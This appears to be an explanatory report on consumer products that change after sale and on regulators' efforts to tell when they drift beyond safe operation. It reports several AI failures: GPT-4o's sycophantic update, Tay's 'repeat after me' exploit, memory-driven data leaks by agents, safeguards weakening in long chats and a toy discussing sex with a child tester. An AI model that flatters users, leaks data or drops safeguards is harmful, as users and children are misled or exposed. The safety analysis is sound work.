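# Consumer products that learn after sale, and how to tell when they are no longer safe

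## What is an adaptive consumer product, and what does it mean for one to evolve beyond safe operation?

An adaptive consumer product is a household device, toy, wearable or chatbot whose behaviour can change after sale. The change can come from learning inside the product, a stored memory of past use, a software update sent over the internet, or a replacement of the AI model that runs on the maker's servers and produces the product's answers. Robot vacuum cleaners that map a home are adaptive, and so are talking toys that depend on a remote chatbot. Many "smart" products are not adaptive. A lamp controlled by a phone app, for example, may always behave exactly as it did when it was sold. Market figures mostly don't separate the two kinds, which is why consultants writing for the British product safety regulator, OPSS (2024), found the size of the market for AI consumer products hard to establish.

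Most safety testing happens before sale. If the product then changes, the test result becomes outdated, and someone has to decide when it is no longer valid. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that gets dangerous household goods recalled, raised this problem in 2021 and 2022.

### Models, parameters and updates

An ordinary room heater turns on when the room is colder than the dial setting and turns off otherwise. Its behavior changes with the temperature, but it follows the same rule for as long as it lasts, whereas a product that learns can change the rule itself.

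The part of an adaptive product that changes is usually a model, a program whose behaviour depends on stored numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the program on examples, compares the output with what the developers wanted, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. A chatbot's model can have billions of parameters. They stay fixed once training stops, so a product can contain a lot of AI without being adaptive.

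Parameters can change again after sale in two main ways. On-device learning adjusts them inside the product, using the household's data. With an over-the-air update, the maker replaces them, or the software around them, in whichever products it chooses.

Picture a portable electric heater that learns the temperature a household likes. It stores 24 numbers, one preferred temperature for each hour of the day, and leaves the factory with all of them at 20 °C. Whenever someone turns the dial by hand, the heater moves the number for that hour a quarter of the way towards the new choice:

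new stored temperature = old stored temperature + ¼ × (chosen temperature − old stored temperature)

If the household keeps asking for 24 °C at ten in the evening, the stored number goes from 20 to 21, then to 21.75, and after five corrections to about 23. The heater then warms the room to 23 °C at ten without anyone touching it. The 24 stored numbers are its parameters, and its model is little more than a table. The heater also has a thermal cut-out, an electrical part the model can't control, that switches the power off if the casing gets too hot. The maker can also send updates. If an update made the stored number move half of the way to the requested temperature instead of a quarter, every heater would learn in bigger steps, and two corrections would do what five did before.

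### Risk, safety and the unit in the laboratory

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard causes harm and the severity of that harm. It does not define "hazard". *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Consumer Products* (Guerriero, Master and colleagues, 2020), a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, gives a workable definition of a hazard as a potential source of physical harm, or a situation that makes such harm more likely. The heater's hot grille is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often a curtain ends up against it and how bad the fire is.

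The EU defines a "safe product" as one that presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, provided these are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for health and safety. The product must meet this standard under normal or reasonably foreseeable use, for as long as people actually use it. A heater that learns can therefore meet the definition in its first month and fail it in its thirtieth. Any product that does not meet the definition is a "dangerous product". Assessors must also consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where its nature requires it. The definitions do not say how much risk is acceptable.

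Conventional tests are physical and happen early. Guerriero and colleagues describe laboratories dropping a device to see whether it shatters into sharp pieces, parking a vehicle on a slope to see whether the brakes hold, and setting products alight to see how they burn. In forum slides published by CPSC (2021), Deborah Prince of the testing and standards organisation UL says a traditional safety standard contains requirements for construction, protection against injury, performance, production tests, markings and instructions.

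A laboratory tests a few units and draws a conclusion about millions. The inference is valid only if every unit that leaves the factory matches the sample, which production tests are meant to check, and if each unit then stays the same in use, apart from wear. No item on Prince's list covers the second condition for a product that learns. After a year, the heater in a nursery and the heater in a garage have different parameters, and neither matches the heater in the laboratory.

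Mahmood Tabaddor, also of UL, told the same forum that AI leaves standards testers with no worst case to test. With an ordinary heater, testers can easily create the worst case by turning the dial to maximum and blocking the airflow. If nothing burns, the lower settings are probably safe too. This test still works for the learning heater's heat output, because its dial has a maximum. It works less well for timing, because the danger of heating at three in the morning depends on who is asleep in the room and what someone has left on the grille. It can't be used on a talking toy, which has no maximum setting.

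Tabaddor calculated risk as severity times probability, and added that for AI products it also depends on how many there are, how connected they are and how fast they learn. Suppose a fault gives each heater a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting a fire. With two million heaters in use, that means about two fires a year. An update that raised the chance tenfold would reach every home within days and lead to about twenty fires a year. If one heater learned something unsafe from how its household used it, the danger would mostly be limited to that household.

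At the forum, Dave Wilson of the Consumer Technology Association, the US industry body, argued that a product designed to be safe under human control is likely to be safe under AI control too. He gave the example of a gas burner, whose pilot flame heats a thermopile, a part that turns heat into voltage. The voltage holds the gas valve open, so if the flame dies, the gas stops, no matter who or what turned the burner on. This argument seems right for any hazard that a physical part can sense. The learning heater's cut-out protects against a hot casing in the same way, but it doesn't protect a baby from a bedroom that stays at 28 °C all night, since the casing may never come near its limit.

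A product's safe operating envelope is the set of conditions, outputs and failure rates within which assessors have judged it acceptably safe. A product evolves beyond safe operation when learning or an update takes it outside that envelope, even if every component still works as designed. For example, if the assessors accepted night-time bedroom temperatures up to 24 °C, a heater that a household has taught to keep a bedroom at 27 °C overnight is outside its envelope.

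### The commission's four steps

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the CPSC, whose staff mostly deal with fire, electric shock and impact hazards. In 2020 the agency sponsored the WPI students' project as the first of four planned phases, named identification, implications, impact and iterations. The last phase was to predict how a product's behaviour may change over time.

By the forum of 2 March 2021, the aim had moved from prediction towards measurement. Gil Alterovitz, director of the National Artificial Intelligence Institute at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, gave a talk on what happens when AI keeps learning. He opened with an OpenAI experiment in which simulated hide-and-seek players kept learning and developed odd strategies, until the seekers could never find the hiders. In his slides, he then set two tasks, to develop an "index" for monitoring and measuring,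 and to determine when a product "evolves beyond safe operations".

The staff's own version followed on 19 May, in CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021). Its four questions, applied to the heater, run like this:

1. Screen: does the product have AI or machine-learning components? The heater has a sensor, a processor and a rule that revises itself.
2. Assess: what can those components do? They can choose a temperature and switch the heat on with nobody in the room.
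3. Analyse: how might this affect people? The staff wanted foreseeable interactions here, such as a guest, a pet or a pile of laundry.
4. Monitor and measure: "When AI/ML learns is the next iteration still safe and reliable?" The staff wanted to know whether, and how far, the technology transforms the product or the way people use it.

The first three steps are close to what any safety engineer does with a new appliance, but the fourth has no counterpart in a test before sale. The staff described it as measuring the product's transformation against "pre-established parameters", which here means limits, not the stored numbers inside a model. Somebody has to write down those limits before the product changes, and record how the assessed version behaved as a baseline for judging later behaviour.

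The staff were concerned about products evolving both through data and through over-the-air updates. They adopted a US statute's definition of machine learning, which describes systems that learn and improve from data or experience without explicit programming. "Improve" is ambiguous here, because the process that makes the heater steadily better at matching what the household asks for also takes it to 27 °C.

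When an ordinary heater starts a fire, the agency can buy the same model in a shop and try to repeat the accident. This is harder with a heater that learns, because a new one still has all its numbers at 20 °C. The staff warned that continual change would make it hard to replicate incidents consistently, and speakers at the forum had made a similar point about products that are "not static in nature".

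A second staff report, *Applied Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Test and Evaluation Program for Consumer Products*, came out on 24 August 2022 and is listed among CPSC's *Other Technical Reports*. According to *CPSC Report Outlines Steps for AI/ML Safety Reviews* (2022), a summary in the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter, the chief technologist kept the four steps and worded the last as monitoring conditions to determine if or when AI "evolves beyond safe parameters". The chief technologist also proposed examining a product's functions, the larger system that contains the AI, and the input data together with the interpretation of the output. The last of these would catch a heater whose sensor sits in a draught and reports a cold room all winter.

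### Recognising a product that learns

Only the screening step has a worked-out procedure. Guerriero and colleagues, who were undergraduates, interviewed eight AI experts and ten CPSC employees, collected 34 survey responses from CPSC staff, and used the results to build two decision trees.

The first decision tree tests whether a product is "AI capable", meaning that it has a data source such as a sensor, an algorithm that makes decisions, a processor, and a connection that carries data between them. A smoke detector qualifies because it senses the air and decides whether to sound the alarm. A standard refrigerator does not, because opening its door only closes a circuit that turns on a light.

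The second tree, for machine learning, requires a product to monitor its outputs, measure differences between them, and use those differences to build a model that changes what it does next. The students' example is a robot vacuum that records where it runs into furniture, compares one trip with the next, and revises its map. The learning heater also qualifies because it records each turn of the dial, calculates the difference from its stored number, and adjusts that number.

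The first test is very broad. If a smoke detector counts as AI, so does almost anything with a sensor and a chip, and very few of those products will ever change. The students also suggested looking for many "if" statements in the code, which they admitted was a simplification. This is misleading for modern products, because their parameters determine their behaviour and their code may contain few such statements.

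The second test is much more accurate for on-device learning, but it can miss changes that come from outside the product. A toy that sends a child's words to a remote chatbot might not monitor, measure or model anything itself, yet its behaviour can change overnight if the maker switches to another chatbot. Anyone screening for adaptive products would also need to ask who else can alter the product, and how.

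Both trees also assess only capability. Guerriero and colleagues pointed out that the CPSC cannot easily get software from manufacturers and may lack the resources to analyse it, so they advised judging products by their behaviour. The university put *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Consumer Products* online without editorial or peer review. CPSC staff still used its criteria in their May 2021 report, but reworded the machine-learning part to include adjusting and adapting behaviour over time.

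### What the staff left undone

Alterovitz's slides call for an index but do not supply one, and the May 2021 report contains neither an index nor a numerical limit for any product. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Prince presented at the forum, provides for a new assessment after a "sufficiently large change" to the learning part, but Prince's slides don't define how large. In January 2022 the CPSC was still looking for methods. Its notice of a second forum, CPSC (2022), invited manufacturers and laboratories to show how they test such products, including any ways of evaluating changes after purchase, and referred to the need to establish an adequate methodology. Product Safety Letter's account of the August 2022 report describes steps but gives no thresholds.

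The steps did not become a rule either. Every page of the May 2021 report carries a notice that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it. The staff leaned towards voluntary standards written with industry, and they expected to be short of people with software and AI skills. No statute directed them to regulate AI itself, though the agency's general powers cover consumer products that contain it. It was also hard to point to many injuries. In 2024, the consultants writing for OPSS still found limited evidence of concrete harm, though they relied only on desk research.

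Early in 2026, three US senators asked the CPSC how it would protect children from AI in toys. Mondaq's *Playtime With AI?* reported that the agency had issued no formal guidance on such toys. Later that year, Product Safety Letter reported that the agency's budget request had gone forward without a commission vote because there was no panel of commissioners to hold one. In August 2026, CPSC staff published a strategy for the agency's own use of AI, such as analysing injury data and screening imports. It calls for continuous monitoring of high-impact systems, which would be rolled back to an earlier version or suspended if their performance degrades. The strategy does not address products that learn in people's homes.

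## How does a product's behaviour change after it is sold?

The same formula describes a heater, a talking toy and a chatbot:

output = f(input, parameters, memory)

The input is what reaches the product now, such as a temperature reading or a spoken question. The parameters are the model's stored numbers. Memory is what the product keeps from earlier use and uses when it acts, and f is the software that combines all three. In simple devices the line between parameters and memory is somewhat arbitrary, since the learning heater's 24 stored temperatures could count as either. The line is clear in a chatbot, where memory is text that the model reads and the parameters are the model itself.

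An ordinary heater always gives the same output for the same input, because its function f and its parameters are fixed and it has no memory. An adaptive product's behaviour can change by six routes.

| Route | What changes | Trace it leaves | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device learning | Parameters, in one home | A changed setting or schedule, but no new version number | Often nobody, since ordinary use drives it; some products ask the user first |
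| Learning across the fleet | Parameters, in every home that gets the next version | A new version number, if the model sits in the product | The maker, using data from users |
| Over-the-air update | f, parameters or both | A new version number and a changed file | The maker |
| Replacement of a remote model | f and parameters, on the maker's servers | Often nothing on the product | The maker, sometimes with the user's consent |
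| Memory and long conversations | Memory | Stored notes, which the user may see in part | Mostly nobody |
| A frozen model in a changing home | Input, or what counts as the right response to it | Nothing | Nobody |

### On-device learning

The Nest Learning Thermostat, a wall control for home heating and cooling, is the product on sale closest to the learning heater. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* explains that the current model learns from the adjustments people make during the day and can then change the temperatures in its schedule and the timing of the sleep setting. It can also add energy-saving periods, based on the location of the owner's phone or on its own motion sensor.

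The owner chooses how much control to keep over the schedule. In Automatic mode, the thermostat changes the schedule and notifies the owner. In Suggestions mode, it proposes changes for the owner to approve, and the Off setting stops the changes. The software version stays the same, so the notifications and the altered schedule are the only visible signs of a change. Owners can also erase what the thermostat has learned, which Google suggests when a household's routine changes a lot. The erasure is permanent, and after an accident it could remove evidence.

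Products of the same brand can learn different amounts. According to Google's *An introduction to learning*, two older Nest models build a schedule from their owners' habits by default, while the plain "Nest Thermostat" learns only how long the home takes to reach a set temperature.

Those older models choose only temperatures that a person has set at least once, and they act after someone makes similar adjustments a couple of days in a row, according to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*. They can heat at the wrong hour, but not to a temperature that nobody has set.

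The learning heater can. Suppose its maker replaces the quarter-step described earlier with a gentler rule, under which the setting moves once a day by a tenth of the gap:

new setting = old setting + 1/10 × (requested temperature − old setting)

The heater starts at 21 °C, and its user always asks for 28 °C. Each day the heater closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so its setting rises by 0.7 °C on the first day and is 28 − 7 × 0.9ⁿ °C after n days.

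| Day | Setting (°C) | Step that day (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | – |
| 1 | 21.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 24.3 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 26.0 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 27.1 | 0.09 |

The heater's setting passes 24 °C, the night-time bedroom limit imagined earlier, on day 6 and 26 °C on day 12. No daily step exceeds 0.7 °C, and the steps shrink as the room gets hotter, so a check that compared each day only with the day before would show smaller changes each week. This matters when choosing whether a limit should apply to the setting itself or to its daily change.

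### Learning across the fleet

A maker can also pool what many households teach their products and build the next version from it. One way of doing this leaves the raw data at home. OPSS describes federated learning as training a model across many devices while the data stay on each of them. A typical round goes like this:

1. The maker's server sends the current parameters to a selection of devices.
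2. Each device trains on its own household's data and ends up with slightly different parameters.
3. The devices send back the new parameters, or just the changes, and keep the data.
4. The server averages what comes back, usually giving more weight to devices with more data, and the average becomes the next version.

Suppose three heaters each store a temperature for ten in the evening, learned from their owners' corrections. One has learned 26 °C from 30 corrections, another 20 °C from 10, and the third 21 °C from 20. The average weighted by corrections is (30 × 26 + 10 × 20 + 20 × 21) ÷ 60, or about 23.3 °C, so the household that turned the dial most often has the most influence. If the maker sends that average to every heater, the household that likes 20 °C gets a room more than three degrees warmer without anyone there asking for it.

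Phone keyboards that predict the next word are an established example of products that learn after sale. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) cites earlier work on federated training of the language models in Gboard, Google's keyboard. Such products can be slow to learn from new data. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), privacy law had restricted the developers of SwiftKey, Microsoft's keyboard, to typing data from 2018 or earlier. They could train on recent data only after they adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no one person's data noticeably affects the result. They then updated the models for several regional versions.

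Chatbot makers can learn from conversations and from users' ratings of answers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces. Users who leave the setting on agree to share their data but have no say in how the next version uses it. Ratings are also inherently biased, because people rate how an answer seemed to them at the time, which can differ from whether it was safe to follow.

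### Updates and replaced models

In 2020 the European Commission assumed that the AI in a product would normally be "frozen" at sale, but said that software updates could still alter the risk. In CSES's earlier report for OPSS, *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), manufacturers said they often used over-the-air updates to fix errors or replace models, and sought new certification documents when an update added functions or changed the risk. Several had not seen extensive changes in their products after sale. These accounts come from the manufacturers themselves and predate chatbots in household devices.

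An over-the-air update is the easiest change to trace because it has a new version number and a new file that a laboratory can compare with the old one. Undoing an update can be harder than tracing it. Google once asked owners of a malfunctioning device not to factory-reset it while a fix rolled out, and promised instructions to those who already had.

A company can replace a model that runs on its servers without changing the files on the product itself. Google is now doing this to speakers that people bought years ago. Google's *Gemini for Home* announced that an assistant built on Gemini, the company's family of large AI models, would over time replace Google Assistant on existing speakers and displays. Google is also using Gemini to upgrade cameras, doorbells and the app that controls them.

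According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, when a household switches to the new assistant, everyone in it gets the assistant immediately. Compatible devices added to the home later also use it, and devices that become compatible later switch automatically. The household cannot switch back, so one person's decision commits the rest of the family, and compatible products they have not yet bought, to the new assistant.

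A speaker needs firmware 3.76 or higher to switch to the new assistant, but the firmware number doesn't show which assistant is running. To find out, Google tells owners to ask the assistant what it is, look in the app's settings, or check the names of the available voices. The old assistant's voices are named after colours, such as Red, and the new one's are named after plants, such as Pothos. Google's instructions give no model version that an owner could write down and compare a year later.

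Chatbots change in the same way while keeping their names. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model that August. By May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A talking toy that depends on such a service would change with it.

### Memory and long conversations

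A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, answers from a single long text known as the prompt. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the usual arrangement as

prompt = [stored notes ‖ question]

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The assistant puts its notes about the user in front of each new question, and the frozen model responds to both. If a note changes, the answer can change while every parameter stays the same.

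OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's note-taking has become steadily more automatic. In 2024 the chatbot saved notes only during a conversation, and mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on past chats. The 2026 version also revises old notes as time passes, so after July, a plan to visit Singapore that month becomes a trip the user has taken. Users decide whether memory is on, but nobody approves the individual changes.

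Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI warns, however, that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not show everything that influenced it. An investigator couldn't rebuild the full prompt from what the user can see.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how notes affect the answers of 18 models, using 500 cases. In 200 cases, the notes included personal details irrelevant to the question. In another 200, the notes recorded a belief or trait of the user, and the question called for an objective answer. The remaining 100 tested whether the models could use helpful notes. For the median model, irrelevant details distorted the answer in 53% of cases, and the answer sided with the user's recorded beliefs in about 97%. GPT-5.2 did best on both, at 4% and 59%. Models sided with the user much less often when the team switched memory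 off.

Those percentages aren't everyday failure rates, because the team searched for combinations of notes and questions that make models fail, and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. One attempted fix, a strict filter that passed on only notes very similar to the question, cut failures of the second kind from 88% to 14%. But the assistant then failed to use helpful notes in 97% of cases, up from 20%, which is close to having no memory at all.

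*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether unsafe behaviour increases as an assistant accumulates notes. The researchers ran simulated office assistants through about 4,000 harmless tasks each, in a medical practice and a university registry. Every 200 tasks, they copied the memory and gave the same 40 test requests to the assistant and to the same model without memory. They counted a failure only when the model without memory had behaved safely and the unsafe content matched something in the notes.

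The failure rate typically rose with the length of the history. Memory systems that searched widely through old notes reached 30–50%, while one that favoured recent notes stayed at around 10–20%. In one illustration, an assistant at a medical practice copies details from one diabetic patient's notes into its reply to another. Most of the rise remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its sequence. They had picked some test requests because these caused failures in a pilot run, so the upward trend is better evidence than the rates themselves. Requests picked at random showed the same trend at lower rates.

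A chatbot's behaviour can also change within a single long conversation, because the model rereads the earlier messages each time it answers. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. The chatbot might give the number of a suicide hotline at first, but after many more messages offer an answer that broke its own rules. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the figures don't show how often the safeguards still fail. As one remedy, OpenAI added a new kind of memory that lets ChatGPT carry short safety notes from one conversation to another for a limited time.

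*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating persistent memory as a safety boundary of its own, with controls on what a product writes, keeps, retrieves and deletes.

### A frozen model in a changing home

A product can also become unsafe while f, the parameters and the memory all stay as they were. Let g be the right response to each input, meaning what a careful person would want the product to do. The product is safe for as long as f stays close enough to g on the inputs that it actually meets. Two things can spoil this:

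- **Input drift** is a change in the mix of inputs. A family moves its heater from the living room to an unheated garage, and the heater now gets readings that nobody tested.
- **Concept drift** is a change in g. A baby arrives, and the same reading at the same hour now calls for a cooler room.

CSES uses "distributional shift" for when a product performs poorly in an environment unlike the one where its makers trained and tested it. Terminology varies, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues, for example, use "concept drift" for changing data in general.

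Worn sensors usually cause both kinds of drift at once. If the heater's sensor ages until it reads two degrees low, its readings shift, which is input drift. The right response to each reading also changes, because a reading of 20 °C now means the room is at 22 °C. The heater keeps following its old rule, so it overheats the room by two degrees.

Robot vacuum cleaners can fail in more ways because they have many sensors. CSES cites a review for the European Commission that found at least ten kinds, including infrared sensors that detect drops such as stairs. These generally shine light at the floor and register a weak reflection as an edge. Dust on the sensor or a new black rug also weakens the reflection, so the robot may no longer cross a floor that it used to clean. That failure is harmless, but a sensor that wrongly registered a strong reflection could let the robot fall down the stairs.

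Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an email assistant 1,867 real messages from the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the energy company, as it approached its collapse in 2001. The messages grew more numerous and more sensitive over time. Unsafe replies accumulated both with and without memory, though a running total can only go up, so this rise proves little by itself. Counting failures over time also could not separate the effect of memory from the effect of the changing mailbox, so the team turned to fixed test requests.

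### Feedback loops

In the heater's 12-day path, the user wants 28 °C whatever the heater does. Often, though, a product's actions affect what people do next, and the product then learns from that, which creates a feedback loop.

Suppose that the user gets used to each new temperature, wears lighter clothes, and always asks for two degrees more than the current setting. Because the gap never closes, the setting rises by 0.2 °C every day and reaches 26 °C on day 25. Each step is less than a third of the 0.7 °C step seen before, but the setting stops rising only when it reaches the dial's maximum.

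A product can also create a feedback loop by treating a lack of corrections as approval. A heater that learns this way will keep an overheated bedroom hot, because people don't adjust the heater while they are asleep. Nest's Suggestions mode avoids this by asking the user before it changes anything.

Some products save notes that shape their later behaviour, which creates a feedback loop. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work inside a user's computer and save notes in plain files. In their example, a user asks the agent for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent writes itself a note on how to do the job. Weeks later it finds the note, follows it, and exposes passwords. The team gave such agents 20 tasks each and varied the amount of unrelated, routine material in their memory. Unsafe behaviour became more frequent in all seven combinations of model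 and software platform, and no agent ever flagged a problem. With 20 tasks, a single task changes the rate by five percentage points, so the agreement among the combinations is stronger evidence than any single rate. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether agents that keep their own memories stay too agreeable from one session to the next, and suggests trying filters on what they write down.

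Feedback loops can also affect a whole fleet of products. People can rate only the answers that the current version gives them, so a model trained on those ratings learns only from the kinds of answers its predecessor gave. If the predecessor flattered people and they liked it, the next version may flatter them more.

### How much do current products learn?

CSES asked in 2021 whether the models in consumer products were still learning once on sale, and found no clear answer. The makers' own documents now provide a rough one. The Nest thermostat learns at home, but only to adjust a heating schedule. Apple told users that Face ID, its system for unlocking a phone with the owner's face, would refine its stored data with use. Google's speakers change mainly through changes Google makes. ChatGPT accumulates memory between model replacements.

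OPSS reported in 2024 that the cloud software behind smart speakers constantly learns from voices and conversations. If that is right, the learning happens on the maker's servers and reaches the speaker as a new version of the service. The speaker itself would not learn from its household.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes deployed agents as having fixed parameters that operators rarely or never update. Updates need training equipment and a new round of safety evaluation, and they risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The researchers stored short lessons from each task as text, without changing the parameters. On simulated banking tasks, with corrections supplied after failures, the success rate of the stronger of two models rose from about 25% to 40%. The lessons also carried over to other models, so a product can retain what it has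 learned if its maker replaces the model but keeps the memory.

Other researchers are trying to make it practical for models to learn by changing their parameters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests whether a model that learns 20 facts this way, one at a time, can still use the early ones. It compares this model with the original model given the relevant fact in its prompt. Work on test-time adaptation goes further by letting a model adjust its parameters on the inputs it receives during use, without anyone supplying the right answers. Neither Google's documents on its speakers nor OpenAI's on ChatGPT's memory describe anything like this.

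*In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that test reports and safety reviews refer to one exact file, so a model that learns after release loses the benefit of them. It proposes a way for a language model to keep updating its parameters while the released file stays identical, and it includes a proof that training cannot leave the permitted range. The proof concerns only the file, so the model's answers could still change. If such methods reach products, inspectors could no longer rely on comparing files to detect learning, because a model that had learned for a year would have the same file as the one that passed the tests.

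## What has happened when products changed in use?

Most of the publicly documented incidents began with a maker's update or a long conversation. Learning inside the home hardly appears among them.

### Two Nest products

The Nest Learning Thermostat adapts to its owners, but an ordinary software update left many of them cold in January 2016. Nest sent out the update in December, and its co-founder Matt Rogers said the bug "didn't show up for about two weeks", according to NDTV Gadgets' *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprint of a New York Times column. The bug then drained the thermostats' batteries and shut them down during a cold spell. The columnist had set the heating to 70 °F (21 °C) overnight but woke at four in the morning to a crying baby, whose room had fallen to 64 °F (18 °C).

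Owners raised the problem on Nest's forum and on social media. eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016) reported that it followed software version 5.1.3, that Nest said it affected a "small percentage" of users, and that the company had released a corrective update by 18 January. Google's release notes list another version on 21 January, also meant to help thermostats that had become slow or unresponsive.

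A repair sent over Wi-Fi can't reach a thermostat with a flat battery, so owners of those units had to follow a nine-step procedure. They had to take the device off the wall, charge it from a USB cable for 15 minutes, put it back, press a series of buttons and charge it again for at least an hour. Nest offered an electrician to people who couldn't do this. The restart could also erase some stored energy data, which an investigator might have wanted. Neither account reports an injury, though the columnist warned of danger to babies and to elderly or ill people, and of burst pipes in empty houses.

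Two years earlier, Nest had used an update to remove a hazard from its Nest Protect smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. People could silence some alerts by waving an arm near the alarm. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) warned that people moving near the alarm during a real fire could stop it from sounding immediately. AP's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014) reported that Nest recognised the problem and halted sales in April 2014. The recall of all 440,000 or so alarms followed on 21 May, about seven weeks after the last sale. Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage.

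Owners did not have to return their alarms, because Nest switched the feature off remotely in every alarm that was online and linked to a Nest account. People who had never connected their alarms had to do so first, and the CPSC asked all owners to check in the app that the button for the feature had gone grey. The alarms had been unsafe from the first day because they left the factory with the feature on, and the change after sale fixed the problem.

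That fix works only if the maker still sends updates. The consultants' 2024 study for OPSS lists as a potential harm that makers may stop updating smart appliances before the appliances reach their average lifespan.

### Tay and a flattering ChatGPT

Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft told people on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Within 24 hours, hostile users got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

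Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a product that its users corrupted, but only part of the story is about learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) reported that anyone who tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay could make it post whatever followed. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack". It is unclear how much of Tay's other posts came from what it had learned in earlier conversations. Repeating on command requires no learning, so Microsoft could have found that flaw before release, but no test before release can sample what users will teach a product afterwards.

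OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is much better documented, because the company published two accounts of what went wrong. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

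The company's timeline runs as follows:

- **Thursday 24 April 2025:** OpenAI starts to release the update, and completes the release on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching usage and feedback, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as they expected. Late that night they change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation, to reduce the damage.
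- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

Five days is quick compared with the thermostat's weeks, and users didn't have to do anything because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. But many people were exposed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Neither account names anyone who was harmed. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so users who noticed it had nothing to check their impression against.

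OpenAI first blamed too much weight on short-term feedback, and in a second account explained how that had happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

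Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a share w of the total weight, then

honest score = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering score = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest and flattering answers score equally when w, the weight given to approval, is one third. One change that raises w to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. A second such change raises w to 0.4 and puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. Either change would pass a test on its own, but training on both would push the model towards flattery.

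This is a real example of a fleet-wide feedback loop. OpenAI saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later tests by Pulipaka and colleagues also linked memory to siding with the user.

### Talking toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. For the 2025 edition it bought four toys with AI chatbots inside. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, could fully test only three, because the fourth, a small plastic robot, never held an internet connection for long enough. The three were:

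- Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio for ages 3 to 12, which has no connection with the AI model of the same name
- Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen, for ages 5 to 10
- Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, sold without an age range

The researchers asked each toy where to find dangerous household objects and how to use them. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, first early in a conversation, then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. If a toy let them enter the child's age, they reported the answers it gave with the age set to 5.

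| Toy | Mature topics early in a conversation | The same topics after ten minutes or more | What a parent can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Usually professed not to know and changed the subject | Kept its limits, and declined to discuss weapons even in a story about Norse warriors | Full transcripts |
| Miko 3 | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Kept little or nothing from one question to the next, so no long conversation developed | A summary, which showed 19 minutes in a week with over an hour of use |
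| Kumma | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sex explicitly and at length | Nothing |

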